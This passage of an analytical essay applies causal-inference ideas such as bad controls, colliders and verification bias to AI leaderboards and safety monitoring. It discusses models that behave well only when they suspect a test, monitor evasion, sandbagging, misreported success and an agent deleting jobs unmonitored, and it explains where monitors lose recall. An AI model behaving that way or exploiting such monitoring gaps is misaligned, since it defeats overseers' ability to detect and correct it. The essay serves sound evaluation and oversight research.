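Zilinskas and his co-authors show in the most detail how style control changes a current leaderboard. They analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA in which a French-speaking user chose a winner, and reconstructed the text each user could see when voting. Their main analysis covers 116 models. Like Arena, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for presentation, first for formatting alone and then for formatting, length and language together.

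The coefficient on bold text depended heavily on the other controls. One standard deviation more bold text went with 20.4 percent higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting, and with 11.0 percent higher odds when it also included length and language. In the full regression, one standard deviation more length went with 8.3 percent higher odds. These effects are modest for a single vote. Between two otherwise equal answers, the added bold text would raise the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 52.6 percent, and the added length would raise it to about 52.0 percent. Vocabulary variety had a larger coefficient than either, at 16.8 percent.

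Small advantages add up when a model formats nearly every answer in the same way. Under the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard uses a different adjustment and a different set of votes. In July 2026, turning on style control there moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

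The adjusted order will look more plausible to many people, but Zilinskas and colleagues rightly call this weak evidence, because the expectation that GPT-5.3 should lead comes from other evaluations. They compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation was 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on the other six benchmarks too. These differences were all small enough to be chance, so the benchmarks give no evidence that adjusted ranks measure capability better, nor firm evidence that they measure it worse. The Epoch index also lacked scores for GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, two of the models that moved most.

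The full adjustment probably removes some substance. Vocabulary variety can reflect technical terms, which an expert answer often needs. Bold text looks more like pure presentation. Its coefficient was 15.8 percent when users voted after one exchange and 3.1 percent when they voted after several. Perhaps voters rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

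More votes of the same kind would not show whether bold text biases voters or is a sign of a well-organised answer. Models that format heavily tend to have higher raw ratings, and both explanations predict this.

### Reversing which answer is longer

An experiment can change the length directly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The researchers set the levels by telling the model how deep, precise and complete to be. The better piece was longer in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, so a regression would have had little basis for separating length from quality.

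Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the difference in length. They kept the excellent piece and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which was now longer than the excellent piece by about as much as it had been shorter before. For example, if the excellent piece had 1,400 words and the weaker one 700, the new version would have about 2,100. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 pairs again. They had preferred the excellent piece 70.3 percent of the time, and now preferred it only 43.7 percent.

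To divide the original advantage into two parts, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent piece as much as being shorter now hurt it. With Q for quality and L for length:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about 66 percent of the excellent piece's advantage was associated with its length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 44 to 94 percent.

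The experiment shows that changing the length of the weaker piece, along with whatever else the rewriting changed, can reverse lawyers' preferences. It does not show that two-thirds of their preference was bias. The definition of quality included completeness and depth, and a weaker memo that is three times as long may well cover more of the relevant points. The calculation counts any such improvement as an effect of length. In the original comparisons, lawyers preferred the better piece about as often when the length gap was smallest (64.0 percent) as when it was largest (65.7 percent). They may have been responding to which piece was longer rather than how much longer it was. If so, a regression that treats length as a smooth scale would fit their preferences poorly.

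### Choosing a remedy

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This takes almost no extra work and shows which models' positions depend on the adjustment. In the example of model A, readers would see scores of 10 and 3, and the score they want, 7, lies between them. The right score lies between the two only if useful detail and padding both raise the raw score and the adjustment removes both without adding other errors. Even then, readers can't tell from the two scores where in the gap a particular model lies.

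Randomising the length deals with hidden common causes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting models for shorter or longer answers when overlap is poor. An operator could go further by randomly assigning a length instruction to each question and comparing the models under the same instruction. The comparison should be by instruction rather than by the number of words written, because the model affects the number of words. AlpacaEval's data allow a rough comparison of this kind. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 had nearly equal raw win rates under the concise prompt (9.4 and 9.2 percent), the ordinary one (15.8 and 15.7) and the verbose one (23.2 and 24.4). Yet their length-controlled scores for the ordinary prompt were 30.2 and 25.3 percent. The adjustment separated two models that had performed about equally under every instruction, and the data provide no evidence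 that this separation was correct.

Rewriting the answers comes closest to measuring what most readers want to know, at least for formatting. A program can strip out bold text and headers without changing a word, so an arena could show the plain version to a random half of its voters and measure the effect of formatting directly. Changing an answer's length always changes its content, but an editor, human or machine, can remove repetition and filler while keeping every distinct point. For model A, this would remove the 3 points from padding and leave the 7. The editor would have to treat every model's answers the same way, and someone would have to check that it had not corrected errors or dropped useful detail.

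Hu and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write a reference answer to each question in each of five length bands, and compared each model's answer with the reference in its own band. The judge's win rates then came within about one point of human voters' on the same pairs. They also used this method to test direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and tends to make its answers longer. For the largest model, this training raised the win rate by 8.3 points against the usual references and by 7.0 points against length-matched ones. Most of the gain therefore remained after matching, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because they use different reference answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a set length may change its quality.

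I think an existing leaderboard should at least publish rankings both with and without adjustment for length and style. When a decision depends on the result, an experiment is worth running, and I think it should include edits that only add padding.

### Comparing agents

Leaderboards for agents also have to choose what to adjust for, and they sometimes adjust by excluding cases. Until October 2026, Arena scored agents on how quickly they recovered from a failed command, using only sessions in which a command had failed. Whether a command fails depends partly on the agent, so this filter conditioned on a post-treatment variable. Suppose one agent makes 100 errors and fixes 80, while another avoids the easy errors, makes 20 hard ones and fixes 5. The second agent has a lower recovery rate (25 percent against 80 percent) even though it leaves fewer errors unfixed (15 against 20). Arena noticed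 that its score gave no credit for flawless work and now counts failures per command. In September, it had made a similar change to its score for how well agents respond to correction, which had covered only the turns after a user corrected a mistake.

Arena also launched an Alignment Index in October 2026, which ranks agents by failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Anyone comparing agents this way has to decide whether to adjust for session length. An agent that works for longer has more chances to misbehave, and the extra misbehaviour really does harm its user, just as useful detail really does help a reader. But a longer session also gives the monitor more text to flag by mistake, which resembles a judge's tendency to score padded answers higher. Adjusting for length would remove both the real misbehaviour and the false flags that come with longer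 sessions. A better approach is to have people check a random sample of each agent's sessions, estimate how often the monitor is wrong about each agent, and correct the agents' measured failure rates for those errors.

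## Finding what caused a behaviour

When a model gives a wrong answer or refuses a request, its developer often wants to know why. The model may have copied a user's suggestion or suspected it was being tested. The econometric warning about bad controls applies almost unchanged, because the developer wants to measure the effect of the suggestion or suspicion, and much of the transcript came after it and may have been affected by it.

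### Running a question with and without a hint

OpenAI's intervention evaluations, which Guan and colleagues introduced alongside their comparison of monitor scopes, test whether a monitor can detect that something in the prompt influenced a model's behaviour. The researchers run a model many times on the same problem, using a plain prompt in the control arm (X = 0) and adding something to it in the intervention arm (X = 1), such as a hint that a professor thinks the answer is D. Y is 1 if the model shows the behaviour of interest, here choosing D. A monitor reads the run and reports whether the hint influenced the answer. Other versions add a user's opinion about who was wrong in a personal dispute, or a warning that developers will not deploy a model that shows dangerous knowledge.

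The researchers tell the monitor in both arms that the prompt contained the addition. This is false in the control arm, but it keeps the monitor's instructions identical, so any difference in its verdicts must come from the runs.

Guan and colleagues work through a question with four options. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks D 25 percent of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses:

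P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

total effect = 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60

R = 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71

R, the ratio that Bürger and colleagues applied to facts about patients, is the smallest share of the D answers in the intervention arm that can be due to the hint. In this example R is 71 percent, while the true share is 0.80/0.85, or 94 percent. The true share is higher because it includes every run where the model follows the professor. In a quarter of those runs the model would have guessed D anyway, and R excludes them because the hint didn't change the answer.

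The calculation assumes that the hint does not lower the overall rate of D answers. If it did, the total effect would be negative and R would be meaningless, so the researchers exclude such problems. Even in the remaining problems, the hint may turn the model away from D in some runs. Suppose it turns the model away from D in 10 percent of runs and towards D in 70 percent. The rate of D answers is again 0.25 − 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.85, but the hint has now changed the answer in 0.70/0.85, or 82 percent, of the runs that end in D. R is therefore a lower bound on the true share, and equals it only if the hint never turns the model away from D.

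Nobody can tell which D answers the hint caused, because each run happens either with the hint or without it. Guan and colleagues therefore ask only whether the monitor flags enough of them:

sensitivity = min( 1, share of D answers flagged / R )

A monitor that flags half of the D answers gets a sensitivity score of 0.50/0.71, or 0.71. One that flags 71 percent of them gets the maximum score of 1, whichever D answers it flags. The final score is this sensitivity multiplied by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for the control arm and one for the intervention runs that did not end in D.

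Full marks can hide a lot of misses. Take 100 runs with the hint, of which 85 end in D, 60 because of the hint and 25 regardless. A monitor that flags 60 of the 85 gets full marks. It may have caught all 60 caused answers, but it may equally have flagged the 25 others and caught only 35 of the 60, or 58 percent. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the sensitivity score is an upper limit on the share of caused cases that a monitor catches, and they add the matching lower limit:

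max( 0, (share flagged + R − 1) / R )

The gap between the limits can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained three small models to disclose such influences in their reasoning. When scores were averaged across tasks, those based on the upper limit rose in all 27 comparisons and those based on the lower limit rose in 26. But on one logic task, a model's upper score rose by 12.5 points while its lower score fell by 6.2, so the data don't show whether the monitor caught more of the caused answers after training.

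Guan and colleagues recommend problems where the behaviour is rare without the intervention, such as open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. Such problems narrow the gap between the two limits. If the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, the hint caused every hinted answer and the two limits are equal.

### Selecting runs by what the model did

The sensitivity score uses only runs in which the model gave the hinted answer. That answer is a post-treatment variable, since both the hint and the model affect it. Selecting on it is harmless when the aim is to describe one model. A developer who asks how often a monitor will catch this model following a hint wants the rate among those runs.

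Comparing the rate between models, or before and after training, is riskier. Imagine testing two models on 1,000 runs with an obvious hint and 1,000 with a subtle one. When either model follows a hint, its reasoning mentions the hint 90 percent of the time if it is obvious and 20 percent of the time if it is subtle. The models are equally open and differ only in how often they follow obvious hints.

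| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious hints followed | 400 | 50 |
| Subtle hints followed | 100 | 100 |
| Followed hints that the reasoning mentions | 380 of 500 (76%) | 65 of 150 (43%) |
| Followed hints that it does not mention | 120 | 85 |

Model B looks much more secretive, although it is just as open about each kind of hint and follows fewer hints silently. Whether a model follows a hint is a collider here:

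model → follows the hint ← how obvious the hint is → reasoning mentions it

Training a model to resist obvious hints could therefore look like training it to hide its reasons. Reporting unmentioned hints as a share of all 2,000 runs (6 percent for A and about 4 percent for B) avoids the problem.

Young's hint study kept only wrong answers that matched the hint. Each of the 12 models received about 3,000 hinted questions, and the study kept between 565 and 1,324 answers per model. Young calls these influenced cases, although some of the models would probably have made some of the same mistakes without a hint. Only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39 percent of cases where the hint cited a professor, and in 72 percent where it was about the model's own earlier answers. Models that followed different mixes of hints would therefore have different overall shares even if they were equally open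 about each type. The mix can't explain the whole spread between models, but it could change the order of models with similar scores.

Looking only at correct answers raises the same difficulty. In another of OpenAI's evaluations, a monitor checks the reasoning behind each correct answer for a known solution method. A stronger model solves harder problems, and if those require more written reasoning, it will score higher without showing more of its reasoning on any given problem. Looking only at misbehaviour can also mislead, because a better-behaved model may misbehave only in unusual situations.

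Fu and colleagues test each model on the same problems before and after training, and keep only the problems where the intervention raised the rate of the behaviour both times. This removes differences in the mix of problems, but the result doesn't cover problems where training stopped the intervention from working.

Chance can also decide which problems qualify, because an intervention with no effect will appear to raise the rate about half the time. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain a worrying earlier result, in which monitors seemed to get worse at detecting deliberate underperformance late in a model's training. The model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose by then, and many of the selected wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. The researchers now use 60 percent of the runs on each problem to decide whether it qualifies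 and the rest to compute the score. With this rule, too few problems qualified late in training to report any score.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every evaluation and then misbehave in ordinary use. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in 10 to 15 percent of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models.

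The cheapest way to study its effect is to compare transcripts that mention a test with those that don't. Bharadwaj summarises work by the interpretability company Goodfire and AISI, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. A comparison of transcripts alone would be weak evidence for that conclusion, because a blatantly harmful request may both arouse suspicion and provoke a refusal:

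mention of a test ← blatant request → refusal

Refusals would then be more common in the suspicious transcripts even if suspicion had no effect. Suspicious transcripts are also not all alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) separates reasoning that treats the request as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of safety. In Qwen3-32B, compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the reasoning treated the request as a test of ability.

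An evaluator might instead drop the transcripts in which the model says it suspects a test, and report how it behaved in the rest. Suppose a safety test has 500 dramatic scenarios, which look staged, and 500 mundane ones. Suppose also that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and always says when it does.

| Scenario | Voices suspicion | Misbehaves if it suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|
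| Dramatic | 80% | 40% |
| Mundane | 10% | 4% |

The evaluator wants to measure how often the model would misbehave if it never suspected anything, and the true figure is 22 percent of scenarios. The model misbehaved in 58 of the 1,000 transcripts, or 5.8 percent. Dropping the transcripts in which it was suspicious leaves 58 of 550, or 10.5 percent. That is still less than half the true rate, because the filter removes most of the dramatic scenarios, where the model is most likely to misbehave. An older model with the same tendencies but no suspicion would show 22 percent, so the newer model would look about twice as safe after filtering.

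In this example, the evaluator could get the right answer by calculating the rate separately for dramatic and mundane scenarios and averaging the two. That works because the type of scenario was fixed before the model saw it and is the only link between suspicion and misbehaviour. With real transcripts, the evaluator would have to identify and record every such link.

Psychologists and political scientists make a similar mistake when they drop participants who fail a manipulation check, a question testing whether they noticed the treatment. Some also drop people who guessed the purpose of the study, which is even closer to dropping transcripts in which a model voices suspicion. Montgomery and colleagues cite a warning by Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2015) that the people who fail a check under one treatment may differ from those who fail under another, even if the failure rates are equal. Likewise,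 two models might each voice suspicion in 20 percent of transcripts but in different scenarios, so equal rates would not make the filter safe.

### Changing the awareness itself

Researchers can run the same scenario on a model again while changing how strongly it suspects a test, which they can't do with a person. The results depend a great deal on how they make the change.

The simplest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests this on a model whose output contains a marker more often when a situation looks like an evaluation. Stating that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a model can be evaluated while in deployment.

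A model may still be aware that it is being evaluated after mentions of evaluation are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) trained models to add type annotations to Python code more often in settings that resembled evaluations. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of an evaluation remained. One model still used annotations 7.0 percentage points more often in the test-like settings, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. A filter that drops transcripts in which the model states its suspicion would therefore keep many in which it acts on that suspicion without stating it.

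Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used it to push models towards or away from awareness of being tested, then measured their behaviour on safety tasks. Anthropic did something similar for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. According to a speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more.

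These experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of transcripts, because the researchers made the change themselves. But they establish the effect of the steering, which may not be the effect of awareness. The steering could also act on behaviour directly:

steering → awareness → refusal

steering → refusal

The concepts that researchers try to steer overlap inside models. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming features did.

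Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, estimated how much of the effect bypasses awareness. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning, then held each one at its average level in the rest of the reasoning. Without this intervention, 12.6 to 51.8 percent of transcripts mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. With 5,000 neurons fixed, at most 1.4 percent did.

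In QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, refusals of harmful requests also fell. To test whether this was because the model stopped mentioning that it was being tested, Feng and colleagues looked at questions where it never mentioned a test, whether or not they fixed its neurons. Refusals on these questions fell from 56.5 to 46.4 percent when they fixed 30,000 selected neurons, but only to 54.5 percent when they fixed 30,000 random ones. Whether the model mentions a test is a post-treatment variable, but the comparison is fair for these questions because both conditions include the same ones.

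The researchers then repeated the change while preserving the part of the network's output that lies along a direction associated with refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals. They divided the original fall into three parts:

| Route from the neurons to refusal | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Missing mentions of a test in the reasoning | 4–10% |
| Weaker unspoken awareness, or other internal changes | 39–47% |
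| Direct contribution to refusal | 48–57% |

Changed awareness can therefore account for at most about half of the fall. The estimate comes from one model and one benchmark, and it may understate the direct effect on refusal, because one direction per layer may not capture everything that drives refusal. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similar overlap, some of its extra misbehaviour after steering would have been unrelated to whether it suspected a test.

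### Simulated users and negative controls

An experiment that changes only a prompt can still go wrong when a language model plays the part of a human user, as Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Intervention*. Suppose researchers want to compare two health-coaching agents and tell the model to act as a 30-year-old man. One agent discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. The model may infer from the technical conversation that the man is a serious athlete. The researchers would then be comparing an athlete's opinion of one agent with a less active man's opinion of the other.

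Let A be the agent, L the traits in the prompt, X the traits left unstated and Y the user's rating. A real randomised experiment would average the ratings over the same population for both agents:

Σx E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] P(X = x | L)

The simulation averages them over a population that depends on the agent:

Σx E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] P(X = x | A = a, L)

In training data, people's traits influence which conversations they have, so a model treats the conversation as evidence about the person. The conversation cannot change a real participant's past.

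Lin and colleagues detect the problem with negative control outcomes, which are outcomes that the treatment cannot affect but that depend on the same hidden traits. After the conversation, the researchers could ask the simulated man whether he exercised regularly last year. If 60 percent of the simulated men say yes after talking to one agent and 40 percent after talking to the other, the agents have changed who is answering. The total variation distance measures the size of the shift:

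½ Σz | P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L) |

Here the distance is 0.2. Lin and colleagues found such shifts in several major families of models. Sampling noise alone makes the distance larger than zero, so a small value is weak evidence of a shift. A badly chosen control can also give false reassurance. For example, if the users' eye colour stays the same, that is almost no evidence that their fitness stayed the same.

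Stating more traits in the prompt can partly remedy this. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users about a trait after conversations with both agents. They then chose one of the answers at random and added it to the prompt for both conditions. This reduced the bias substantially when the trait was relevant to the treatment and the outcome. Less relevant traits gave inconsistent results and sometimes made the bias worse.

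Telling a model that it is not in a test probably carries a similar risk. The model may infer something about the kind of user who would say so, and become more cautious as a result. An evaluator could check by asking the model to guess the user's occupation or purpose, with and without the sentence. If the guesses differ, the sentence has changed more than the model's estimate of whether it is in a test.

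The neuron experiment shows a limit of such checks. Fixing randomly chosen neurons, a negative control on the treatment, had only a small effect on refusals, which suggests that general damage to the network explains little of the fall in refusals. Accuracy on tests of general ability, which suppressing awareness should not affect, also did not change. But about half of the fall did not come through awareness, and neither check could have detected this, because neither random neurons nor general ability has a special link to refusal.

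## Building and scoring labelled data without selecting on the outcome

Misbehaviour is rare, so a random sample of transcripts would be mostly uneventful. The easiest way to collect labelled transcripts is therefore to have people read the ones a monitor has flagged. But keeping only those transcripts conditions on the flag, and misbehaviour is only one cause of flags.

### What flagging does to a dataset

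Suppose we have 10,000 transcripts of coding agents, of which 200 are bad, meaning that the agent misbehaved. This 2 percent rate is realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe monitor evasion in around 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share. If the monitor flags 60 percent of the bad transcripts and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the good ones, it flags 120 bad transcripts and 490 good ones, or 610 in all.

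Suppose also that a tenth of the transcripts involve security work, which tends to set off the monitor whatever the agent is doing:

misbehaviour → flag ← security work

Agents misbehave equally often on security work and other work, and the monitor catches 60 percent of the bad transcripts in both. But 294 of its 490 false alarms come from security work.

| | Bad, among all transcripts | Bad, among flagged | Bad, among unflagged |
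|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 12 of 306 (4%) | 8 of 694 (1.2%) |
| Other work | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 108 of 304 (36%) | 72 of 8,696 (0.8%) |

An analyst with only the flagged transcripts would conclude that agents misbehave nine times as often on other work as on security work. A classifier trained on those transcripts would learn to treat security work as evidence against misbehaviour. This is harmless if a team uses the classifier only on flagged transcripts, as a second-stage filter, because the association is real in that group. If the team used it on all transcripts, the classifier would underestimate the risk in security work.

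### Police records and the people nobody stopped

Researchers who study racial discrimination by police have argued about the same problem. Police records include the people officers stopped but leave out those they saw and ignored. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, showed that if officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, comparing how they treat stopped people of different races gives a biased estimate of discrimination.

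In a made-up example, officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians, and 100 in each group are doing something serious. The officers stop all of those, plus 100 white and 300 Black civilians over something minor. In serious cases they use force against 20 percent of white civilians and 24 percent of Black civilians. In minor cases the rates are 2 percent and 3 percent. Officers therefore use force in 22 of 200 stops of white civilians (11 percent) and 33 of 400 stops of Black civilians (8 percent). The records seem to show leniency towards Black civilians, although officers use force against them more often in both kinds of case. Knox and his co-authors reanalysed published findings and concluded that the usual comparison can severely understate discrimination or hide it completely.

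Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that such records can still answer a narrower question. They considered a prosecutor deciding whether to charge people the police have arrested. The arrest happens before the prosecutor forms any view of the person's race, so it is not a post-treatment variable for the prosecutor's decision. An analyst can estimate discrimination in charging if, among arrested people with the same recorded facts, race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would have treated each person under either race.

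In the policing example, an analyst whose records included the seriousness of each case could compare equally serious cases and find the true gaps of 4 points and 1 point. Without that information, the condition fails because the stops are biased. Even the right answer to the narrower question leaves out the harm of the extra stops, which helped raise the number of people subjected to force from 22 to 33 per thousand. The case for using the records seems stronger for prosecutors, who work largely from a written file, than for officers, who may decide to stop someone and to use force within seconds of each other.

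A laboratory that compares the severity of two models' flagged transcripts faces the problem that Knox and his co-authors describe. If the monitor flags one model for less serious behaviour, that model's flagged transcripts will look milder. But if the laboratory wants to know whether its human reviewers go easier on one model, it should study the flagged transcripts, because those are the ones the reviewers judge. It still has to compare transcripts that would look equally serious with the model's name hidden.

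### Estimating what the monitor missed

Verification bias is a related error in medical research. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a positive test than after a negative one, so a study of only biopsied patients misses many of the cases the test failed to detect. The test then appears to catch more disease than it does.

The same thing happens with the 10,000 transcripts if people review only the 610 the monitor flagged. They find 120 bad transcripts, all of which the monitor caught, so its recall looks like 100 percent when it is 60 percent. Its false positive rate also looks like 100 percent, because every good transcript they read is a false alarm. Only the precision is right, at 120 of 610, or 20 percent.

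Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, gave a correction for cases where the decision to verify depends only on the test result and other recorded facts. Applied to a monitor, it is

recall = P(bad | flag) P(flag) / [ P(bad | flag) P(flag) + P(bad | no flag) P(no flag) ]

The flagged transcripts supply everything except P(bad | no flag), so reviewers also have to read some of the transcripts that the monitor passed. A random 5 percent of the 9,390 unflagged transcripts is about 470, and reviewers should find about 4 bad ones among them. Each represents about 20 unflagged transcripts, so the monitor missed an estimated 80 bad ones. It caught 120, which gives a recall of 120/200, or 60 percent.

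This estimate is rough. If reviewers find exactly 4, the 95 percent confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 22 to 203, so recall could be anywhere from 37 to 85 percent. There is also about a 2 percent chance that they find none, which wouldn't show that the monitor misses nothing. When n random draws turn up zero cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Here that means as many as 60 missed transcripts and recall as low as 67 percent.

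Reviewers can estimate the number of missed cases more precisely, without reading more transcripts, by sampling some transcripts more heavily and weighting the results. Suppose 1,390 of the unflagged transcripts scored just below the threshold and contain 60 of the missed cases, while the other 8,000 scored very low and contain 20. Reviewers read 200 from the borderline group and 270 from the low-scoring group. They count each missed case they find in the borderline group as 1,390/200, or about 7, and each one in the low-scoring group as 8,000/270, or about 30. On average, this gives the correct total of 80. The standard error falls from 39, for a uniform audit of the same size, to 30. A uniform audit would need about 750 transcripts to be as precise. Without the weights, the estimate would be about 186 missed cases.

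Weighting works only if every transcript had a known, nonzero chance of review. An operator who reads only borderline transcripts learns nothing about the low-scoring ones, which would probably include any from an agent that had learned to evade the monitor. Anyone building a labelled dataset should therefore record how each transcript was selected and with what probability.

### Scoring a detector separately on right and wrong answers

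Even good labels can mislead if a detector's score mostly reflects something easier to detect. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi found an example in FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of reasoning transcripts in which people had marked whether the written reasoning actually produced the answer. Their reanalysis, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), reports that 233 of the 340 unfaithful transcripts (69 percent) had wrong answers.

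They measured detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On 633 transcripts, scoring each one only by whether its answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, at least as good as any of the purpose-built metrics. One popular metric, which measures how much the answer changes when steps are deleted from the reasoning, got 0.349, worse than guessing.

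Wrongness scores well because the benchmark's unfaithful transcripts have wrong answers more often than its faithful ones do. In the full set of 1,303 transcripts, 49 percent of the pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful transcript have a wrong answer only in the unfaithful one, so wrongness ranks them correctly. It ranks another 9 percent backwards and ties on the remaining 42 percent. Ties count half, so the AUROC is about 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. A detector could get that score by detecting only whether the answer is wrong.

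Angdembay and colleagues therefore scored the detectors separately on right and wrong answers. A language-model judge scored 0.830 on right answers but 0.679 on wrong ones, where most of the unfaithful reasoning was. The metrics they tested on wrong answers did no better than chance could explain.

Correctness is a post-treatment variable, since the reasoning helps to produce the answer, so it would be a bad control in a study of whether some training method makes reasoning unfaithful. Comparing transcripts with equal correctness is appropriate here because we want to measure what the detector adds for someone who already knows whether the answer is right. We still can't use the separate scores to rank models by faithfulness, because each model gets different problems right.

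The annotators could probably see whether each answer was correct, and they may have been more likely to call reasoning unfaithful when the answer was wrong. The 69 percent may therefore partly reflect how they labelled the data.

### How companies test their monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic use offline monitoring for their internal agents, meaning that a monitor reads each transcript after the agent has acted. After five months, OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts among tens of millions of coding transcripts and none at the highest severity, according to IT Brief UK, a trade publication. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported.

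*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. If the monitor catches all 40 blatant cases among the 200 bad transcripts but only 80 of the 160 subtle ones, its recall is 60 percent. Its recall would be 100 percent if it were measured against employees' reports of the blatant cases.

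In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it tested its monitors mainly on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written or staged to contain behaviour a misaligned model might show. One monitor, which read both prompts and responses, flagged every transcript in a synthetic set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour, but almost none of the transcripts that used the best attack devised by a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It also flagged about 1 percent of real internal traffic. That figure mixes real cases with false alarms and omits whatever the monitor missed, so it measures neither the rate of misbehaviour nor the monitor's recall.

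A high flag rate on synthetic attacks doesn't show that a person would see a real one. A second stage discards 95 percent of this monitor's flags, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week from the whole system. When Anthropic planted five attack transcripts in a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. Anthropic also regularly changes the filters in this stage without measuring the effect on recall. In two incidents, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on more dangerous behaviour.

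The recall of the whole system is a product:

share monitored × share flagged × share passed to people × share that people recognise

Each factor is a share of the bad transcripts that remain after the previous step. If the factors were 80, 90, 80 and 90 percent, the system would catch 52 percent of bad transcripts, but its operator could truthfully report a flag rate of 90 percent. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

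The share monitored can be small. In April, Anthropic's monitor sampled 0.2 percent of internal traffic that used tools outside the most common agent software. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later report, describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs while running outside the monitoring. People found out because the jobs were gone, and they had no monitoring record to confirm whether the deletion was a mistake. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

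The same commentary reports that, for almost a year, classifiers for biological misuse did not run on about 133 million exchanges from data-labelling contractors. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept, and found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that were not deliberate tests. This result is reassuring about those 62 transcripts, but it does not estimate what the later classifier missed.

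Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. An audit that treats reviewers' verdicts as the truth would count those correct flags as the monitor's errors.

It is also hard to know whether synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Angdembay and colleagues tested a similar problem with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. They told seven models to justify an answer supplied in advance, and the probes could distinguish this staged reasoning from ordinary reasoning in all seven. The staged examples were the easiest to detect, but in the two models with human labels, probes trained on them did not reliably detect the unfaithful reasoning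 that people had marked. Probes trained on cases where a hint had changed the answer did better in some settings.

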